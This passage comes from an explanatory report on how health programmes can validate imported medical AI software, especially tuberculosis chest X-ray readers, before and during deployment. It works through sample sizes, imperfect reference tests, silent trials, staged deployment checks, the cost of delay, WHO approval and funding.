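Ma and Candès tested a combination of active testing and prediction-powered inference on 19,596 chest X-rays from Stanford. They compared how common an enlarged heart was in patients over and under 40, using between 10% and 20% of the diagnoses. Their estimates were nearly as precise as if they had used three times as many randomly chosen diagnoses and no predictions. The model was trained on the same Stanford collection, so an imported model at a new hospital would probably reduce the number of diagnoses needed by less.

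*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) uses the scores of several models at once. Its method learns which patterns of scores tend to go with each diagnosis from a few diagnosed cases and many undiagnosed ones. With 20 diagnosed cases and 1,000 undiagnosed ones, it estimated accuracy to within 1.5 points on average, across tasks that included predicting hospital admissions in Boston. Its error was 5.6 times smaller than when accuracy was estimated from the diagnosed cases alone. That advantage fell to 3.0 times with 50 diagnosed cases and 1.6 times with 100.

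Those results are impressive, but a random sample of 20 patients at 2% prevalence will usually include nobody with the disease. The method would then have to estimate sick patients' scores without any examples.

All these methods require the diagnosed cases to come from the same population as the rest, so a clinic can't test only people who look ill. Song and colleagues also warn against "double-dipping", or checking a model on cases used to train it, which makes the intervals too narrow. If a supplier has used a clinic's diagnosed cases to adjust the software, the clinic therefore needs new cases to check it.

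### When the reference standard is wrong

So far we have assumed that the sputum test is always right. The next table shows what happens when it is sometimes wrong, using 10,000 people, 200 of whom have tuberculosis. The model's true sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

| Sputum test | People who test positive | Of those, flagged by the model | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 200 | 180 | 90% |
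| Misses 15% of cases at random | 170 | 153 | 90% |
| Also gives a false positive in 1% of healthy people | 268 | 163 | 61% |
| Misses 10% of the cases the model flags and half of those it clears, with no false positives | 172 | 162 | 94% |

Random misses by the sputum test waste tests but don't change the model's measured sensitivity. False positives distort that measurement far more when the disease is rare. A 1% false-positive rate among 9,800 healthy people gives 98 false positives. The model correctly clears most of these people, and each one it clears is counted as a missed case. At 20% prevalence, the model's apparent sensitivity against the same sputum test would be 86%.

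The last row is the most worrying for tuberculosis, because people with early disease may have both a clear X-ray and few bacteria in their sputum. When the X-ray and the sputum test miss the same people, the model appears more accurate than it is.

Collecting more cases fixes neither problem. Repeating every positive test would take 268 more tests and, if the mistakes were independent, bring the apparent sensitivity in the third row back to about 89%. Correcting the last row would take more work, because someone would have to retest or follow up people whose first result was negative.

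Human graders cause a similar problem. Suppose a grader looks at 1,000 retinal photographs, 100 of them with disease, and mislabels 5% of the diseased photographs and 5% of the rest. A model with 90% sensitivity and specificity will appear to catch only 64% of the diseased eyes. With the majority verdict of three such graders, the figure is 85%. Real graders tend to misjudge the same difficult photographs, so a panel would help less than this. Leaving out the photographs they disagree on, as the audit in Tamil Nadu did, probably makes the model look better than it is.

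Statisticians can also estimate the accuracy of two imperfect tests together, without treating either as the truth, by comparing their results in two populations with different prevalence. *Sample size* shows that, with prevalences of 10% and 50%, estimating a test's accuracy to within ten percentage points takes 218 people if the comparison test never gives a false positive, and 1,664 if its specificity is 70%. The method assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful for X-rays and sputum tests.

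### Every subgroup needs its own cases

To measure sensitivity in people with HIV to within five percentage points, a programme needs about 138 tuberculosis cases from that group. If people with HIV make up one in ten tuberculosis cases and overall prevalence is 2%, the programme would have to test 69,000 people at random. Recruiting at an HIV clinic where 10% of patients have tuberculosis would cut that to 1,380, although those patients may differ from people with HIV in the community.

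Comparing groups requires even more cases, because both estimates are uncertain. Measuring the difference between two sensitivities of about 90% to within five percentage points takes about 276 cases in each group, for a total of four times the original 138.

Pass-or-fail tests also become harder to pass. If a programme requires a model to pass the 61-case test in each of four groups, a model with 95% sensitivity in every group will pass all four only 3% of the time. With 180 cases in each group, it would pass all four 43% of the time, but that takes 720 cases in total.

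A test set for software that looks for several diseases can also contain too few cases of the rarer ones. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service* evaluated a product that checks CT scans for 16 findings. The researchers calculated that they needed 59 cases of a finding for a margin of error of ten percentage points. Assuming an average prevalence of 25%, they needed 236 scans, and they analysed 229. A finding present in 5% of those scans would appear in only about 11, which gives a margin of error of roughly 23 points.

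Borrowing information across groups can reduce the number of confirmed cases needed. In the Boston hospital records, Shanmugam and colleagues' method cut the error in estimates for each sex to about a fifth of what 20 diagnosed cases alone would give, and the error in estimates for age and racial groups to about two-fifths. But the method assumes that a given set of scores means the same thing in every group, which may not be true of people with HIV.

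## What should a pre-deployment check decide, and who can pay for it?

A deployment gate is a check whose result decides whether a clinic uses a model, uses it with limits or does without it. A programme can build one in stages. Cheaper stages should come first, because confirmed diagnoses are the most expensive evidence a clinic can collect about an imported model. A clinic that discovers on the first morning that its camera doesn't suit the software can stop there and keep its laboratory tests for patients.

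### Five stages

| Stage | What it can catch | Time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site visit | Poor light, rejected images, missing inputs, a slow connection | One day | Travel and staff time |
| Run on archived cases | A useless threshold, and poor ranking if the archive has diagnoses | Days to weeks | Staff time to find and prepare records |
| Silent trial | Faults in live data, too many or too few referrals, and missed cases if staff test some people the model clears | Two weeks to five months | Laboratory tests, at US$13 each for Xpert |
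| Supervised use | What staff do with the model's answers, and whether patients reach care | One month or more | Extra tests and a supervisor's time |
| Sampled audits | Gradual changes, software updates, new machines | As long as the model is in use | A few hundred diagnoses a year or more |

The times are estimates. The silent trial of Google's mammography model in London revealed a wrong threshold within about two weeks, while a silent trial in Toronto ran for five months.

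A useful checklist for the site visit already exists in WHO's (2024) draft specification for companies that want its approval for tuberculosis software. An annex on risks in the countries where clinics will use the software covers heat, humidity, dust, altitude, power supply, networks, maintenance and software updates. It also covers whether operators know what a good X-ray looks like, how old local patients are, and how common other diseases are. WHO wrote the list for manufacturers, but a site visitor is much better placed to check conditions at a particular clinic, such as whether its generator works.

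Running the software on archived cases doesn't delay anyone's care. The team in Manila (Carnimeo and colleagues) chose its starting threshold this way. But an archive of diagnoses covers only the people whom staff decided to test, and its images may differ from those the software will receive in routine use.

### A model that failed in its own hospital

In a silent trial, staff don't see the model's output. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running such trials in pathology, adds that the model must be frozen, so that nobody adjusts it halfway through.

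*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes how such a trial exposed the failure of a model that used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which children would need surgery for a blockage. The model's AUC was 0.90 on images held back from the original collection. In the silent trial, which ran from August to December 2020, its AUC was 0.50 and it marked all 523 kidneys as blocked.

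The team first suspected age, because the new patients were younger than those in the original data. Adding each child's age and the side of the kidney to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the original model, the AUC rose to 0.84.

That did not fix the threshold. The team had set it to catch 90% of blocked kidneys, but it now caught 99% and ruled out a blockage in only 26% of the kidneys that were not blocked. They then retrained the model with the trial's images and ran a second silent trial, in which the AUC was 0.92 and the model ruled out a blockage in 52% of those kidneys.

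The researchers had built this model themselves, so its failures did not come from moving it to a foreign health system. Anyone could see the first failure without a diagnosis, because no clinic expects every kidney to be blocked. The threshold problem was harder to see, and measuring it required knowing which children later had surgery.

A silent trial can also show whether the model's inputs arrive in time. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) points out that a model may depend on test results that doctors order only once they already suspect the disease. Such a model can look accurate on finished records but have few useful inputs when a patient first arrives. A British hospital X-ray team used its silent trial to choose the software's settings and prepare safety documents, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised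 lung cancer detection*.

Silent trials have no formal guidelines. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported figures such as the AUC, but far fewer described checking the model's outputs against diagnoses made on site. A clinic could therefore run a silent trial and still not learn how many sick people the model misses.

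### Supervision as a rule

Silent trials suit hospitals where someone already reads the images. In a clinic with no radiologist, hiding the model's output may mean that nobody reads the X-ray, and a patient whom the software correctly flagged for tuberculosis could go home undiagnosed.

Supervised use avoids this by letting staff see the output while requiring them to test everyone they would have tested without it, as well as everyone the model flags. This fixed rule is safer than asking staff to watch for bad advice, since the health workers in Kano followed the model's good and bad suggestions almost equally often.

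A trial at this stage can compare clinics that have the model with clinics still waiting for it. Among other designs, *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) suggests a stepped-wedge trial, in which clinics start using a tool at different times. It also recommends setting the criteria for moving to each stage in advance, naming who is responsible, and having a way to switch the model off. A successful silent trial does not by itself justify live use.

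Sampled audits then continue for as long as the model is in use. Aravind's quarterly samples are a good example, but *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in practice.

### Four possible answers

A yes-or-no gate would throw away models that need only a small repair.

| Answer | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
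| Use | The model ranks patients well, and the threshold suits local follow-up care | Google's eye-screening model at Aravind, with a doctor for every ungradable eye |
| Use with a new threshold | Sick people still score higher than healthy ones, but the model flags too many or too few | CAD4TB in Manila |
| Use for some patients | The model works in one group and fails, or is untested, in another | Tuberculosis software for people aged 15 and over |
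| Do not use | No threshold catches enough sick people without swamping follow-up care | The unchanged British COVID-19 model in Hanoi |

Limiting a model to some patients works only if staff can recognise those patients before using it. Staff can easily check age, and a clinic may know who has HIV, but nobody can restrict a model to people whose tuberculosis is advanced enough to show on an X-ray. The limits also have to be written down where the next nurse will find them.

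A small check will often be inconclusive because it finds too few confirmed cases. The sensible default is then to continue supervised use, so that the model can still find extra patients while staff keep collecting diagnoses.

### What waiting costs

The strongest objection to these checks is that the delay harms patients. PATH's *Diagnosing TB earlier with AI-enabled X-rays* describes a hospital in western Kenya where a portable X-ray machine with AI helps staff identify possible tuberculosis within minutes. For a clinic without a specialist, the alternative to an unproven model may be no reading at all. People with untreated tuberculosis also infect others.

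For example, a hypothetical district has 40 new tuberculosis cases a month and finds 20 of them. With a good model it would find 36, and with a bad one 16. The programme will last 24 months.

| Cases found in 24 months | If the model is good | If the model is bad |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 480 | 480 |
| Model installed at once, with no check | 864 | 384 |
| Two-month check that blocks all use | 832 | 480 |
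| Two-month check with supervised use | At least 864 | At least 480 |

A two-month check that blocks all use costs 32 cases if the model is good and saves 96 if it is bad. If p is the chance that the model is bad, the check finds more cases on average when

96 × p > 32 × (1 − p)

which means when p is above 25%. A one-month check costs only 16 cases, so it is worthwhile when p is above about 14%. If the district thinks that one model in ten is bad, neither check is worth the delay.

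These figures assume that the check is always right. If the district instead accepts any model that catches at least eight of ten confirmed cases, the bad model would pass only about 1% of the time, but the good one would fail 7% of the time. The district loses 352 cases each time it wrongly rejects a good model. The break-even chance for the two-month check therefore rises from 25% to 37%. If a model fails narrowly, the district should test it on a second sample before rejecting it for good.

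The figures also hold only if a bad model would go unnoticed for two years. If routine audits would expose it after six months, installing it at once would lose only 24 cases, and the two-month check would be worthwhile only if p were above 57%. Good monitoring after installation can therefore partly replace a long check beforehand.

The result depends most on how good care already is. If the district were finding 34 of its 40 cases without any model, a good model would find only two more a month and a bad one would find 18 fewer. Blocking use for two months would then make sense even if the chance of a bad model were only 1%. So the objection to delay is strongest where care is poorest, which is also where imported models could help most.

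Supervised use largely resolves the objection. Since the model can only add tests, the district still finds at least its usual 20 cases if the model is bad, and at least 36 from the first month if it is good. The district therefore loses no cases by running the check, however likely the model is to be bad, as long as the laboratory has room for the extra tests.

If the district has room for only half of them, it can start in half of its clinics, chosen at random, and use the others for comparison. A good model would then find about 28 cases a month during the check, and the break-even chance would be about 14%.

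The example counts only cases of tuberculosis. It leaves out false alarms and the damage to a screening programme if people stop trusting it.

### Testing once elsewhere or repeatedly at home

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues want every site to test a model before use and keep testing it. In a shorter version of the 2023 paper, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, they add that some models rely on how a hospital works, such as which tests staff order and when, as well as on facts about patients. If a model that predicts readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they write, one would have to ask how that was possible.

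Youssef and colleagues also argue that a model's usefulness depends on what staff do with its output, which differs between teams, so a test on another hospital's data can't measure it. The trials in Kenya and Nigeria support this argument. Youssef and colleagues take the idea of repeated testing from companies that run machine learning systems at scale and routinely monitor and retrain them.

Other researchers accept much of this criticism but still want external validation. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* agrees that one good result elsewhere proves little, and recommends assessing performance in many places and over time. *From bedside to bench* calls external validation essential for any tool that will be used outside its original setting, and says researchers must repeat it as populations and care change. It also warns that validation is difficult in new ways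 after deployment. One difficulty is partial verification, which occurs when staff send only the people flagged by the tool for a sputum test.

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* takes a position between the two, saying that immediate external validation may not be needed if developers built a model on a large dataset that represents the people who will use it and tested it properly on those data. An imported model rarely meets that condition. The article also warns that demanding external validation from everyone encourages misleading studies that are too small or use unrepresentative patients.

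That warning also applies to local validation, and it is the best reply to Youssef and colleagues. A rule that every clinic must validate every model would produce hundreds of studies with a dozen cases each. They suggest, plausibly, that even small amounts of local data can help adapt a model to a site, and data from a few hundred patients did help the COVID-19 model in Vietnam. But measuring sensitivity takes far more cases than most clinics have, and somebody has to test each retrained copy of a model.

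*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* proposes matching the amount of validation to where people will use the model and how serious its mistakes would be. A hospital that uses its own model mainly needs local tests, while a ministry buying for 300 clinics also needs results from many sites.

In the invented district, results from elsewhere help estimate p, the chance that the model is bad. If good results from similar districts put p at 5%, a two-month ban would lose about 30 cases and save about five. If nobody has tested the model anywhere similar and p is 40%, the ban would lose about 19 and save about 38. A district can therefore use external validation to decide how much local checking is worth doing, but not to replace the local check.

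### What WHO approves and what it leaves to ministries

Tuberculosis software already has a global check. In 2024, WHO invited manufacturers to submit their products, and FIND, a Geneva non-profit, tested them on an independent platform. Six products met WHO's standards for screening people aged 15 and over, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025).

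A second check, prequalification, covers the manufacturer's quality controls and safety records as well as accuracy. WHO's *Prequalification of Medical Devices* lists tuberculosis software among the products that became eligible in 2026, as part of a pilot assessment. A manufacturer can apply only if the product has WHO's policy endorsement. UN agencies, donors, buyers and national authorities use the list of prequalified products as a reference (Europa Press, *La OMS amplía su programa de precalificación de dispositivos médicos con anticonceptivos*, 2026).

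WHO's 2024 draft specification for prequalification covers only software that replaces a human reader of digital X-rays. It assumes that trained radiographers take the X-rays, which may not be true in an understaffed clinic. A manufacturer that relies on studies of an older version of its software must explain why its changes do not affect the results.

An annex gives the number of people a study needs to show that software is not much worse than human readers. The following figures are for readers who catch 90% of cases and a study designed to rule out software that is ten percentage points worse.

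| | Software really 1 point worse | Software really 5 points worse |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases needed | 257 | 758 |
| People tested at 5% prevalence | 6,140 | 16,560 |
| People tested at 2% prevalence | 15,350 | 41,900 |
| People tested at 1% prevalence | 30,700 | 84,800 |

The second column needs about three times as many cases because it is harder to tell a five-point gap from a ten-point one. WHO calls this the more realistic scenario, since thresholds tend to be wrong in everyday use. At US$13 each, 41,900 Xpert tests would cost about US$545,000, and groups such as people with HIV may each need the full number of cases. Hardly any district could afford this, so it makes sense for manufacturers and international bodies to run these studies.

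But the answer they get is about the product, and a district also needs to know about its own machines and patients. WHO leaves health ministries and programme managers to judge whether the software improves care in a particular setting. In its guideline for countries, it also expects programmes to set their own thresholds.

National regulators also approve products rather than clinics. They include India's Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation, Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board, the Rwanda Food and Drugs Authority and the South African Health Products Regulatory Authority. Smaller regulators can rely on the decisions of larger ones, and WHO is trying to make this easier. RAPS's *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators* reports that 12 device regulators are now eligible for a transitional status that may lead to formal WHO listing.

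Relying on another country's approval has limits, however. HealthDay (2026) describes an analysis by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration. Only 2.5% were linked to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated just three for clinical effectiveness. A ministry that treats US authorisation as proof that a device improves care would usually be relying on an untested assumption.

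### Who pays

A site visit and a run on old X-rays cost little more than staff time. Testing people the model has cleared costs much more.

Suppose the invented district X-rays 2,000 people a month, 2% of whom have tuberculosis, and both models falsely flag 10% of healthy people. During supervised use, staff also spend US$6,500 testing 500 randomly chosen people whom the model cleared. They should find about one case if the model is good and about seven if it is bad. If they stop using the model after finding four or more cases, they will catch the bad model about 90% of the time and reject the good one about 3% of the time.

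That check is fairly reliable, but if the laboratory is already full and the model is good, using the 500 tests on flagged people instead would find about 78 cases. The check can save at most 96 cases, and only if the model is bad, so one district with a busy laboratory would struggle to justify it.

Ten districts with the same software, similar X-ray machines and similar patients could share the result. The check would still require 500 tests, but stopping a bad model would save up to 960 cases across all ten. Sharing is harder to justify if the districts differ, since a result from fixed machines in towns may not apply to portable ones in villages.

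A shared regional laboratory could go further by carrying out one full WHO threshold study, with about US$90,000 of Xpert tests at 2% prevalence, and keeping the X-rays to check new versions of the software. If 50 districts split the cost of the tests, each would pay US$1,800. The laboratory would have to keep the X-rays away from suppliers, who might otherwise train their software on them, and add images from new machines as districts buy them. Each district would still need its own site visit and a small local sample.

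Suppliers could reasonably pay a fee for each product tested, since they profit from the sale, but they should not choose the test cases. Large buyers can insist on this. In July 2026 the Global Drug Facility, the Stop TB Partnership's supply service, invited suppliers of tuberculosis software to apply for preselection by 31 December, according to i+solutions' *Diagnostics, Medical Devices and Laboratory Supplies Procurement Notices* (2026). Preselected suppliers can bid for long-term agreements and a place in the facility's catalogue. These agreements could require suppliers to show raw scores, let programmes change the threshold, and provide each new version for testing before it reaches clinics.

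Donors are the natural funders of the shared X-ray collection, because no single district has much reason to pay for it. Global Health EDCTP3's *From AI-powered X-ray analysis to rapid blood tests* (2026) announces more than €10 million for tuberculosis research, including rapid tests and digital tools. About 1% of that sum would cover the Xpert tests for one full threshold study at 2% prevalence.

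The ministry should pay for audits from its own budget, because they have to continue after a donor's project ends and because the ministry can order clinics to stop using a model. A district would spend about US$1,600 a quarter to test 125 cleared people. After a year it would have tested 500 people, enough to catch the bad model about 90% of the time if the software and the patient population had not changed during that year.
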